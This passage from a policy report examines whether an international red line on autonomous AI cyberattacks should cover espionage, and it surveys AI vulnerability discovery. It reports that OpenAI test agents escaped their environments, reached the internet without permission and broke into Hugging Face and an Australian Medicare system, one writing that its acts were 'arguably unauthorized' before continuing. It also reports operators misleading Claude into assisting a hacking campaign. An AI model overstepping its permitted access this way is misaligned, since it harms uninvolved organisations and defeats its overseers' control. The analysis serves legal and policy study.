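The distinction affects the victim's remedies, even though the victim has lost the same data in either case. A state that has suffered an unlawful act by another state can demand reparation and take countermeasures, while the victim of a company can go to the police or sue.

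Governments might also exploit the distinction. If an intelligence service's AI agent were found in a foreign ministry's mail server, the service could claim that a test had gone wrong. Real accidents have now made this excuse believable, so it might help a good deal politically. It would not help much legally, because the service's acts would still be the state's, and state responsibility does not generally require proof of intent.

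### Who intended the intrusion?

Domestic law is also hard to apply to these cases. The cybercrime treaties and most national laws criminalise unauthorised access only when a person commits it intentionally, and a court cannot convict an AI system because it is not a legal person.

Section 478.1 of Australia's Criminal Code, a likely provision for the Medicare case, makes it an offence to cause unauthorised access to restricted data, but only if the person intends to cause the access and knows that it is unauthorised. OpenAI's staff might have caused the access, since they started the agent whose actions led to it. But they had asked the agent to research medical spending, and OpenAI says it learned what had happened only in August. On those facts, nobody at the company had the required intention or knowledge in June.

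The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which would probably apply to the Hugging Face case, raises the same difficulty. Its main offence covers someone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". OpenAI's staff intended their models to break into test software that they had permission to attack, so they did not have the intention the statute requires.

GTG-1002 is a simpler case. The operators picked the victims and approved the intrusions, so they clearly intended them, regardless of who typed the commands. Under a long-standing doctrine in criminal law, people are responsible for crimes they commit through someone who does not understand what is happening, such as a child or a person they have deceived. The operators had misled Claude about the purpose of the work. But a court would hardly need this doctrine, because it could treat Claude as a tool.

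Prosecutors might look for the missing intention in the agents themselves. OpenAI published some of the reasoning its models wrote while working, and one agent at Hugging Face wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" before it continued. If an employee had written that, it would be strong evidence of knowledge. But a company knows things through its people, and there is no indication that anyone at OpenAI read the passage at the time. Australian law attributes the acts of a company's employees, agents and officers to the company, but it is doubtful that a court would accept an AI agent as an "agent" in this sense, because the legal term refers to someone with authority to act for another.

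A second route is through what the company should have known. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping from their test environments. According to OpenAI, one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how significant this was. This looks like carelessness and perhaps recklessness, but it isn't intention, and carelessness is not enough to establish plain unauthorised access under either statute.

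The argument becomes stronger if the break-ins recur. Under Australia's Criminal Code, people also intend a result when they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A company that ran the same kind of test after several break-ins, with no better containment, might meet that standard. A court can also find that a company had the required intention if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Neither rule fits the Medicare intrusion well, because it happened before the Hugging Face attack showed OpenAI how far its agents would go.

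Victims could sue instead. A negligence claim requires only a failure to take reasonable care that caused harm, not intention. However, the Medicare intrusion caused little measurable harm, and a company may prefer to cooperate, as Hugging Face did with OpenAI.

If a red line on autonomous cyberattacks required intention, as criminal law does, it would cover the campaign in which people approved every major step but miss the intrusions that no one approved. If it didn't require intention, a company could cross it without knowing, and companies and governments may be less willing to accept an agreement that treats accidents and deliberate attacks alike.

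Australia has begun to address this gap. In September, its government set up a taskforce to consider questions including whether the Medicare intrusion was a crime. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all the recommendations of the resulting review. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, these include requiring AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, and considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct. The government also plans to create an AI safety regulator and to introduce the legislation in 2027.

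HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, a repost of an Australian news story, reports that officials and the federal police will consider penalties for the worst breaches of the new rules, including an offence of failing to prevent harm. The story also reports that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences for the Medicare intrusion, which Albanese called minor.

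Australia already has an offence of this type for foreign bribery. Since 2024, a company has been liable when an associate bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless the company shows it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. The same approach to AI agents would avoid most of the trouble with intention, because a court would ask what the company had done to contain its agents, not whether anyone wanted them to break in. The court would still have to decide what counts as adequate, including when a company weakens safeguards on purpose. OpenAI did this with the models that entered Hugging Face, to test what they could do without the safeguards.

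## Should the red line cover espionage?

The red line should probably not cover all espionage. The arguments for including it are good reasons to restrict certain intrusions, such as hidden access to power and water systems or break-ins that expose thousands of uninvolved organisations, but weaker reasons to forbid an AI system from reading a rival government's email. Governments rely on intelligence, some of which makes conflict less likely, and they are already bringing AI into intelligence work. The closest precedent, a 2015 promise between the United States and China, covered only one kind of spying, and people still disagree about whether it worked.

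A red line on AI would not restrict espionage that people carry out themselves. Anyone who argues that it should cover espionage therefore has to show what difference it makes when a program, rather than a person, chooses the steps.

### Is the intruder spying or preparing sabotage?

An intruder who can copy the files on a server can often delete them too. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) considers 48 propositions about cyber conflict collected by other scholars, including that attack is a "lesser included case" of espionage. The usual reasoning is that getting in and staying unnoticed is the hard part, so a successful spy needs little extra work to do damage.

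The best-known example is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that Microsoft publicly linked to the Chinese state in May 2023. In February 2024, American agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency reported that the group had entered the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to use this access in a future crisis or war, but they did not report that it had shut anything down.

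Much of the evidence for this conclusion was the group's choice of targets, since a water utility holds little information that would justify years of spying. The security company Dragos later reported that the group spent more than 300 days in the network of a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, and copied data about the layout of the electricity grid. Copying this data is exfiltration, but someone planning to sabotage the grid would also start by collecting it.

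China has denied responsibility for the intrusions. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting had indirectly linked them to American support for Taiwan, and that the Americans present took this as an admission.

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan explained why such discoveries are dangerous even when nobody plans an attack. Suppose State A fears State B and wants early warning of its actions. State A breaks into State B's military networks well before any crisis, because gaining access can take months. State B finds the intruder and cannot tell whether State A wants information or is preparing to disable the network. It is safer to assume the worse, so State B breaks into State A's networks in return. Both states now feel less secure, although each acted defensively.

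Technical evidence often does not help State B tell whether an intrusion is meant for espionage or attack. Pelican (2012), in *Peacetime Cyber-Espionage*, discusses cyber policy scholar Herbert Lin's example of a program that is both a spying tool and a weapon because it collects data until its operator orders it to disable the machine.

AI agents probably make it harder to tell espionage from preparation for sabotage. Investigators can search conventional malware for commands that destroy data, but an agent doesn't need to carry them because it can write them when its operator changes its instructions. Investigators already faced a similar problem with Volt Typhoon, which left little malware to examine because it relied heavily on administrative tools already present in its victims' systems.

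One counterargument is that most intrusions never turn destructive. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. They classified 148 as espionage, 89 as disruption and 35 as degradation, meaning more serious damage to the target's capabilities. The count omits undiscovered spying, so the true share of espionage is probably higher. Pelican also notes that far more spying operations have gone no further than spying than have prepared for an attack.

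Network intrusions sometimes precede war or sabotage. Russian hackers collected military and political information from Georgian networks in the weeks before the two countries went to war in 2008, according to Pelican. The intruders who cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015 had entered the power companies' networks at least six months earlier.

The reply is fairly convincing for a foreign ministry's mail server, which spies have obvious reasons to read and saboteurs have less reason to break, but it is weak for a power company. A state that has prepared to cut off an enemy's electricity in wartime will not do so in peacetime, so many years without sabotage prove little about its intentions. The argument from pre-positioning therefore supports keeping AI agents out of certain systems whatever the agents' operators intend, but it does not show that every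 theft of data is an early stage of an attack.

### Does autonomy remove a limit on spying?

Breaking into networks has required skilled people, who are scarce. Documents that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 suggest how much this scarcity could limit espionage. According to the Washington Post, an NSA programme called GENIE had software hidden on 68,975 machines worldwide in 2011, but its staff of 1,870 could make full use of only 8,448 of them, or about one in eight.

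This shortage of operators protected many possible victims. An agency that can fully exploit only a few thousand machines will choose the ones that matter most to it, and those are unlikely to belong to a town council or a small manufacturer. If AI agents can do the operators' work, the agency no longer has to choose so carefully.

In May 2026, researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a report on what they call highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, or HACCAs. *AI-Cyber Operations*, a Just Security article by one of their colleagues, describes these as AI systems that could conduct cyber operations on their own at the level of sophisticated criminal groups, and possibly of intelligence agencies. A HACCA could work against a well-defended network for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. The researchers expect such agents to reduce the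 labour cost of operations and so intensify competition between states. They also expect the agents to spread, so that a mid-level criminal gang might acquire skills once limited to the NSA's best hackers.

The researchers' rough guess was that HACCAs would become feasible between 2028 and 2030 if past trends continued. AI may already be having a smaller version of the effect. Asianet Newsable's *US And China Reportedly Prepare For High-Stakes AI Safety Dialogue* cites research, reported by Bloomberg, that Chinese state-sponsored groups have more than doubled the volume of their operations by giving repetitive tasks and some programming to openly available AI models. The figure is uncertain because outsiders can't easily count such operations. But people still run these operations, so if even this limited help doubles the groups' output, full autonomy could have a much larger effect.

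Language models can do some of the work of analysts, which weakens the objection that a shortage of people to read stolen data would still limit spying. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the AI system both collected the data and sorted it by intelligence value.

Another objection is that agencies automated espionage long before they had AI agents. The Intercept reported in 2014, also from the Snowden documents, that the NSA had built a system called TURBINE to control hidden software in groups instead of one machine at a time. The agency wanted to manage millions of infected machines. A red line on AI agents might well not have covered TURBINE.

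The scale argument depends on autonomy more directly than the pre-positioning argument does, and it will grow stronger as agents improve. But an agent that reads one ministry's email does no more harm than the team of people who would otherwise have read it. The argument therefore supports a limit on how many targets an AI system may enter, but it doesn't clearly support a complete ban.

### What happens to bystanders?

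Spying can also harm organisations that the spies have no interest in. Two large operations discovered within three months of each other differed greatly in how much of this harm they caused.

In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in an update to Orion, network management software made by the American company SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 customers installed the update, but the service broke further into only a small fraction of their networks.

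The other operation targeted Microsoft Exchange, a widely used mail-server program. In January 2021, a group that the United States later linked to China's Ministry of State Security began using four zero-days in Exchange against selected targets. Around the time Microsoft released fixes on 2 March, intruders started breaking into vulnerable servers indiscriminately. They left web shells, small programs that let someone control a server remotely. The security company ESET soon counted at least ten hacking groups using the same flaws.

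| | SolarWinds | Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | A tampered software update | Four zero-days |
| Who was exposed | Up to 18,000 organisations | More than 250,000 servers, according to the British government |
| Where the spies went further | About 100 companies and nine US federal agencies | Unclear, because so many groups took part |
| Did criminals benefit? | No well-known case | Yes, some installed ransomware |
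| Clean-up | Customers had to check their own systems | The FBI obtained a court order to remove web shells from hundreds of American computers |

Dmitri Alperovitch and Ian Ward argued in the online journal Lawfare in March 2021 that the Exchange intrusions were more reckless than the SolarWinds operation. The US government nonetheless imposed sanctions on Russia in April 2021, partly over SolarWinds, but none on China over Exchange. The White House objected that the Russians had gained the ability to "spy on or potentially disrupt" more than 16,000 computer systems, and that the victims, mostly in the private sector, had to pay for the clean-up. Both objections are about the breadth of the operation rather than the secrets it obtained.

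AI agents could cause this kind of harm without anyone planning it. An agent told to obtain one ministry's email might find that the easiest way is to compromise a software supplier with thousands of other customers. A human team might choose the same method, but its members would have a chance to consider the consequences first.

Harm to bystanders is a strong reason to forbid indiscriminate intrusions and backdoors that others can use, but it is no reason to forbid an intrusion that affects only the ministry.

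### Can espionage keep the peace?

Opponents of a ban point out that spying has benefits. Governments tend to prepare for the worst when they do not know what a rival is doing, and intelligence can correct their mistaken fears. Pelican recounts a 1962 argument by the legal scholar Julius Stone, made after the United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on arms inspections. Stone thought that without inspections, each side had to spy to be sure the other was not preparing a surprise attack. He described a good inspection system as basically "a system of reciprocal espionage" with an international umpire.

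The usual example is the U-2, an American aircraft that photographed the Soviet Union from high altitude without permission. The flights revealed that the Soviet military was much weaker than Americans had thought, and Pelican argues that this knowledge did more for stability than less accurate intelligence would have.

Christopher Baker, another legal scholar, extended the argument to treaties in 2004. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a state can prepare for a scheduled inspection and hide part of what it has been doing. Baker treats espionage as a back-up that makes states more willing to cooperate, because they have a better chance of catching a partner that cheats. The 1972 treaty on missile defences openly relied on intelligence gathering. The two superpowers promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", which mainly meant spy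 satellites.

Compliance with an AI agreement would also need checking. A government that suspected a rival of secretly building forbidden agents might have to break into the rival's laboratories to find out, so a complete ban on espionage could remove one of the few ways to enforce the rest of the red line. Lohn notes that governments also defend their own networks partly by entering those of their rivals, which gives them warning of their rivals' capabilities and intentions.

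These benefits are real, but the Cold War examples are weaker evidence than they seem. A satellite photographs a missile base from outside the country's territory, and its camera cannot be used as a weapon. The U-2 did enter Soviet airspace, and when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960, the crisis wrecked a summit in Paris. Stone distinguished spying that warns of an attack from spying that reveals when the other side is vulnerable to one, but he did not explain how to tell which kind a rival was doing. Volt Typhoon's data on the electricity grid would belong in the second group if the American agencies are right. Pelican accepts that computers make the distinction harder but still concludes that the benefits far exceed the danger, without trying to measure either.

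Even if spying reassures a state about a rival's intentions, it does not have to be autonomous. Human operators could approve each step, as they did before. But the victim sees only the intrusion and usually cannot tell how much of it a human approved, so a ban on autonomous espionage alone would be easy to evade and hard to enforce.

### Would governments give it up?

What is known about states' current behaviour suggests that they would not accept a red line that covers espionage. In May 2026, the US Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, as a step towards using their AI models on classified systems. According to June press reports cited by Just Security, Anthropic was helping the NSA use its Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. It is not public whether "offensive" here means spying, disruption or both, or how much the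 model does without human approval.

A presidential memorandum issued in the summer of 2026 goes further by creating a programme in which private companies, under government control, may conduct surveillance and disruptive operations against foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against American interests. The companies may not target a group that belongs to a foreign government or works wholly under its direction. But they may assume that a group has no connection to a government unless the intelligence agencies can clearly show one.

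The memorandum forbids operations that are likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack. Just Security points out that it does not exclude AI agents. The US government has thus drawn its own line for these companies based on harm. The programme is partly intended for breaking into systems to spy on people.

Other states seem to be moving in the same direction, though the evidence is thinner. That same summer, Taiwan reported a "first-of-a-kind" AI-assisted operation against it, and it suspected groups linked to China. The Israeli AI company Dream concluded that AI agents had carried out the operation, from scouting government systems to copying data, and had then moved on to the government's IT suppliers.

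Distrust makes an agreement even harder. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Biden, said that Chinese officials naturally regard an American proposal to limit any capability "as being a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Biden administration did reach one agreement with China on AI, in November 2024, to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but it did not require either country to give up something it did every day.

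Opponents of inclusion also argue that a ban everyone breaks would damage the rest of the agreement. If the parties caught each other spying every month, they might stop taking seriously a rule against AI systems that shut down hospitals. The rule protecting diplomatic mail is evidence against this, because it has survived constant violation. But that rule is part of a larger arrangement that benefits every state with embassies daily, and a new agreement on AI would have no such support at first.

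### The promise of September 2015

The United States and China have tried to ban one kind of cyber espionage by agreement. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. The promise covered trade secrets and other confidential business information.

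The promise did not cover spying for national security. A few months earlier, the US government had discovered that intruders had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people from its personnel office. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, named China as the leading suspect and said, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." The promise did not prohibit operations like this one, nor would it prohibit stealing a foreign ministry's email.

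In its June 2016 report *Red Line Drawn*, the security company FireEye examined 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. The number of active break-ins it observed fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. CrowdStrike, a competitor, was more sceptical at first. It reported attempts against seven technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the announcement, the first of them the next day.

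FireEye's figures do not show that the promise caused the fall, because the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before it. There are several other explanations:

- In May 2014, the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for stealing commercial secrets, which embarrassed China and may have made the work seem riskier.
- In August 2015, the Washington Post reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions over commercial theft. On this account, China responded to the threat, and the promise merely recorded its decision.
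- Xi was reorganising the armed forces and campaigning against corruption, which may have stopped officers from hacking companies for private gain.
- The remaining hackers may have become more skilled and harder to detect, so that FireEye saw fewer of the break-ins that took place.

These explanations are compatible, and the promise may still have contributed. The request was narrow and backed by a specific penalty, which probably helped.

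American officials later accused China of breaking its commitment. In March 2018, the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese cyber theft from American companies had continued. That December, prosecutors charged two men over the Cloud Hopper operation, and Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said the conduct violated China's commitment. China denied the accusations. The EU later put two men on its sanctions list over Cloud Hopper.

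The intent requirement makes such disputes hard to settle. A stolen engineering file on a jet engine is useful to both an air force and an aircraft manufacturer. To prove a violation, the United States would have to show that the Chinese government meant to help a company, which usually requires knowing where the file went after the theft.

Supporters of inclusion can cite this history to show that a major power accepted a limit on spying and that measured intrusions stayed low for a while. Opponents can reply that the limit lasted perhaps two or three years and exempted the spying that governments care about most. This reply seems stronger the closer the red line comes to covering all espionage. The history gives less support to the opponents' fear of damage to the wider agreement. In October 2017, when Donald Trump was president, the two governments still reaffirmed the promise along with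 their other cyber commitments from 2015, although those other commitments required little of them.

### What the UN norms leave out

No UN norm of state behaviour forbids espionage, and the omission was probably deliberate. The UN expert group that drew up 11 voluntary norms in 2015 worked by consensus, and its members included states with large intelligence services, such as the United States, China, Russia and Britain.

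Some of the norms affect how states spy. Under one, states should take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain for technology products and to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions". The backdoor in the SolarWinds update looks like a hidden function, though a spy might deny that it was harmful. Under another, states should respect two UN resolutions on privacy in the digital age, which Brazil and Germany proposed after the Snowden documents revealed American surveillance of their leaders. The resolutions express concern about mass surveillance, but they do not forbid one government from reading another's email.

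The norm on critical infrastructure prohibits damage and impaired service, so it does not clearly cover pre-positioning, which means gaining access to a system for use in a later attack. Volt Typhoon entered water and power companies without stopping any service. The intruders would violate this norm only when they used their access to cause damage or impair service, and by then it would be too late to prevent the harm.

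A new permanent UN forum on these questions, the Global Mechanism, held its first substantive session in 2026. Kiribati urged states to put the 11 existing norms into practice before considering new ones, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). South Korea and Germany suggested ransomware and the protection of critical infrastructure as topics for the detailed work due to begin in December. China insisted that important decisions require consensus. If that view prevails, a single state with an active intelligence service could block a norm on espionage.

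### Have the United States and China discussed AI intrusions?

The United States and China have discussed some kinds of cyberattack. In early September 2026, before the summit that launched their AI dialogue, Washington was planning to raise AI-directed cyberattacks, according to a Nikkei report cited in Stan's *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (2026). It wanted the two countries to cooperate on monitoring such attacks and suggested asking AI laboratories on both sides to "police themselves", according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the summit that the two sides had talked about uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, as Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) recounts. Neither of those topics includes spying by governments.

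The official announcements were vaguer. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The quoted passages do not mention intrusions or define "incident".

Nothing reported from the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen filled this gap. On 10 November, Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In an interview after the meeting, he emphasised human control of military decisions. He also complained of "dangerous" Chinese AI models that people were using in cyberattacks, but said American laboratories should respond by keeping their technological lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,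 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about what the channel should cover. The technology policy analyst Paul Triolo suggested that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on incidents that do grave physical or economic damage, such as an AI system attacking a hospital by mistake and forcing it to close.

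Under Chan's version, neither government would have to report an agent that quietly copied the other's email. Under Triolo's version, an intelligence service that deliberately sent an agent into a foreign ministry's network would have to report its own spying, keep silent, or claim the intrusion was an accident.

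## How do AI systems find vulnerabilities, and what have they found?

An AI system usually finds vulnerabilities by reading a program's code, guessing where it could go wrong, and running the program to check. By November 2026, security firms had confirmed about 6,000 flaws that Anthropic's models had found in open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The software's maintainers had fixed 629 of the flaws reported to them. Two earlier projects, a US government competition and Google's Big Sleep, found far fewer flaws. In both, the AI systems worked on code that their operators could lawfully test and did not enter anyone else's computer.

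### How the search works

Fuzzing is the older way to automate the search for vulnerabilities. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random or slightly altered inputs, such as damaged video files, and records which ones make it crash. Many crashes happen because the program read or wrote memory it should not have touched, and an intruder can sometimes exploit such an error to break in. Fuzzing costs little and requires no understanding of the program. But if the program takes compressed files as input, most random changes produce a file it rejects immediately, so the fuzzer seldom reaches the code that handles valid files.

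A language model can read the code and work out what a valid file looks like. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers use one. They put a program and its source code in a container, an environment sealed off from the internet and other systems, and ask the model to find a security flaw. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program with inputs that should make it fail if the guess is right. If the program does not fail, the model revises the guess or tries another. At the end, it either describes a flaw and how to reproduce it or reports that it found none.

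The researchers run many copies of the model at once, each focused on a different file. To save money, they first have the model rate every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain a flaw. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that processes data from the internet might get a 5. Another copy filters out trivial findings, and human experts check the most serious ones before Anthropic reports them.

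Running the program matters because language models make plausible mistakes. A tool called a sanitizer detects when a program misuses memory, so there is little doubt that the flaws it catches are real. When Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, 112 flaws that an earlier model had found, Mozilla confirmed all of them. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because these are easy to verify. A flaw in a program's logic, such as a way to skip the password check, may not crash anything, so reports of such flaws would probably not all be confirmed.

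Systems built for defence also write a patch. They look for the underlying cause, change the code, rebuild the program, and check that the input no longer makes it fail and that the program still passes its own tests. These checks miss many bad patches. In *SoK*, a study of the US competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents repair flaws and asked human reviewers to examine the patches that passed every automatic check. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches hid the crash without repairing its cause, and one stopped an image program from crashing but made it produce the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Newer models may do better than the early-2025 model these agents used, but a patch is still harder to verify than a crash.

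### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams had to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers took real programs, including the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and planted flaws modelled on previously discovered ones. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that the answers could not have been in any language model's training data.

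Seven of 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Their systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 challenges, and each team had $85,000 to spend on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second. Each system ran on an isolated network and could reach only the competition's server, the software it needed to build the programs, and the language models.

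The scoring favoured repair, with up to six points for a working patch and at most two for an input that proved a flaw. Late submissions earned less, and inaccurate ones reduced a team's score. A crash was enough to prove a flaw, so teams had no reason to write an exploit that would let an intruder in. In DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ran from 2014 to 2016, systems wrote exploits against their opponents as well as patches.

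The table combines the semifinal results from DARPA (2024) with the final results from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025).

| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

The 43 flaws are 68% of all 63 planted flaws and about 80% of the 54 the systems found, although DARPA describes the 68% as a share of those found. The totals also combine the results of all seven systems, so they overstate what any one system could do.

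Nobody had planted the 18 real flaws, and the teams supplied 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work at a university that was part of the winning team, count 25 real flaws and 12 patches, perhaps because they counted later. On either count, every team's system found at least one real flaw.

DARPA's widely quoted figure of about $152 per task is the cost per successful submission, not per flaw, according to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. A submission could be a proof, a patch, an assessment of someone else's bug report, or a set of these that a team had correctly linked. Total spending on computing and language models was $359,000, or about $5,000 for each of the 54 planted and 18 real flaws. A single system would have spent less, because seven teams were hunting for the same flaws. Even $5,000 is much less than the largest rewards that companies pay people for reporting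 flaws, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Many of the planted flaws were not especially hard to find. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer under good conditions, it found 34 of the 63. It did much better on C programs (30 of 40) than on Java programs (4 of 23), whose inputs often have to follow complicated rules. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to language models. The models could, for example, build a valid PDF or spreadsheet, or work out how to get an input past a filter. But in 15 of the 22 cases the system was examining a recent change to the code, which showed roughly where to search.

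The winner, Team Atlanta, pulled ahead largely because its system kept running after the second- and third-placed systems had stopped. Third-placed Theori relied mostly on language models, while the top two teams combined them with older methods such as fuzzing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. A Theori team member said the team's system would still work without its non-AI parts.

DARPA required the finalists to publish their systems as open-source software. Four teams did so on the day of the results, and the others were to follow within weeks. DARPA and its partner agency for health research offered another $1.4 million for using the systems on important real software. By the time this round ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Wider adoption has been harder because the systems were built for large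 cloud budgets, which volunteer maintainers do not have. Intelligence services can also download the code, and they have the money to run it.

### Google's Big Sleep

Big Sleep is an AI agent developed by Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, and Project Zero, Google's team that looks for zero-days. In November 2024, Google announced that the agent had found its first real vulnerability, a memory error in SQLite, a small database program built into most phones and web browsers. The flaw was in a version not yet released, so no users were at risk. SecurityWeek reported that Google's researchers had tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing and failed.

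The second SQLite case, in July 2025, matters more for a red line. The flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2025-6965. Google's *A summer of security* claims that only attackers knew about it and that they were about to use it. Google's threat intelligence staff had picked up signs of this, and Big Sleep then found the flaw in time for the maintainers to fix it. Because the agent was working from a human lead, the case was less autonomous than DARPA's final.

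Outsiders can confirm only part of this account. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the maintainers' description of the flaw, a memory error that someone could trigger by feeding their own database commands to an application. It affected every version before 3.50.2. Its severity score was 7.2 out of 10, which is "high" on the usual scale, although Google called it critical. Google is the only source for the claim that attackers already knew about the flaw. If that claim is true, a ban on AI vulnerability discovery would have protected the attackers, who had found the flaw without Big Sleep.

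In August 2025, Google announced 20 flaws that its Big Sleep agent had found, mostly in open-source programs such as the video software FFmpeg. The company said that a human expert checked the reports before they were sent, but that the agent had found and reproduced each flaw without human help.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has reported results on a larger scale. In February 2026, it said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source programs, some of which had gone unnoticed for decades. On 7 April, it announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company's researchers wrote that this model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to, and that it had already found thousands of flaws of high or critical severity.

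One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that allowed someone to crash a machine remotely. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw, which the researchers did not consider critical.

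The model's ability to exploit flaws improved much more abruptly than its ability to find them. Opus 4.6 was already good at finding flaws, but when the researchers had it write exploits for a set of Firefox flaws, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. Anthropic had not trained it specifically to write exploits, and the researchers attribute the change to general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. They think the same improvements made the model better at patching. A developer who tries to make a model better at repairing software may therefore also make it better at breaking into software. A model can still be good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them, as Opus 4.6 was, and OpenAI's "Critical" level requires both abilities.

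### Who could use the model?

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners that received access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could also use it to scan their own code and open-source programs. This is close to the early access for defenders that the IDAIS scientists asked for in London later that month.

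Anthropic loosened the restrictions quickly. In June, it gave access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In August, it began using a successor, Mythos 5, to scan code for business customers. They received the findings but could not use the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). In October, it opened three levels of access to security professionals who could show they qualified, with fewer of the automatic blocks that stop other users. Anthropic had expected other companies to build similarly capable models soon, so the restrictions could only give defenders a head start.

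### How many flaws were fixed?

Few of the findings have led to a fix. In April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the possible vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. The table shows two later counts for open-source software. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list that copied them from the dashboard. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

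| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |

The November figures include findings from other Claude models. Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws in May and 12% in November.

In a May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave several reasons for the low figure. Many reports were recent, and maintainers usually have 90 days before the details become public. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic probably misses some patches. Anthropic also acknowledged that its reports were adding to the load of already overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down.

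The first of these reasons was much weaker by November. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May, maintainers would have fixed only about 39% of those flaws after more than five months, and a patch protects only the users who install it.

In Project Glasswing, a defensive programme, discovery is already well ahead of patching. The project would be a candidate for prohibition if the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* campaign's example about zero-days that outpace patching covered discovery alone.

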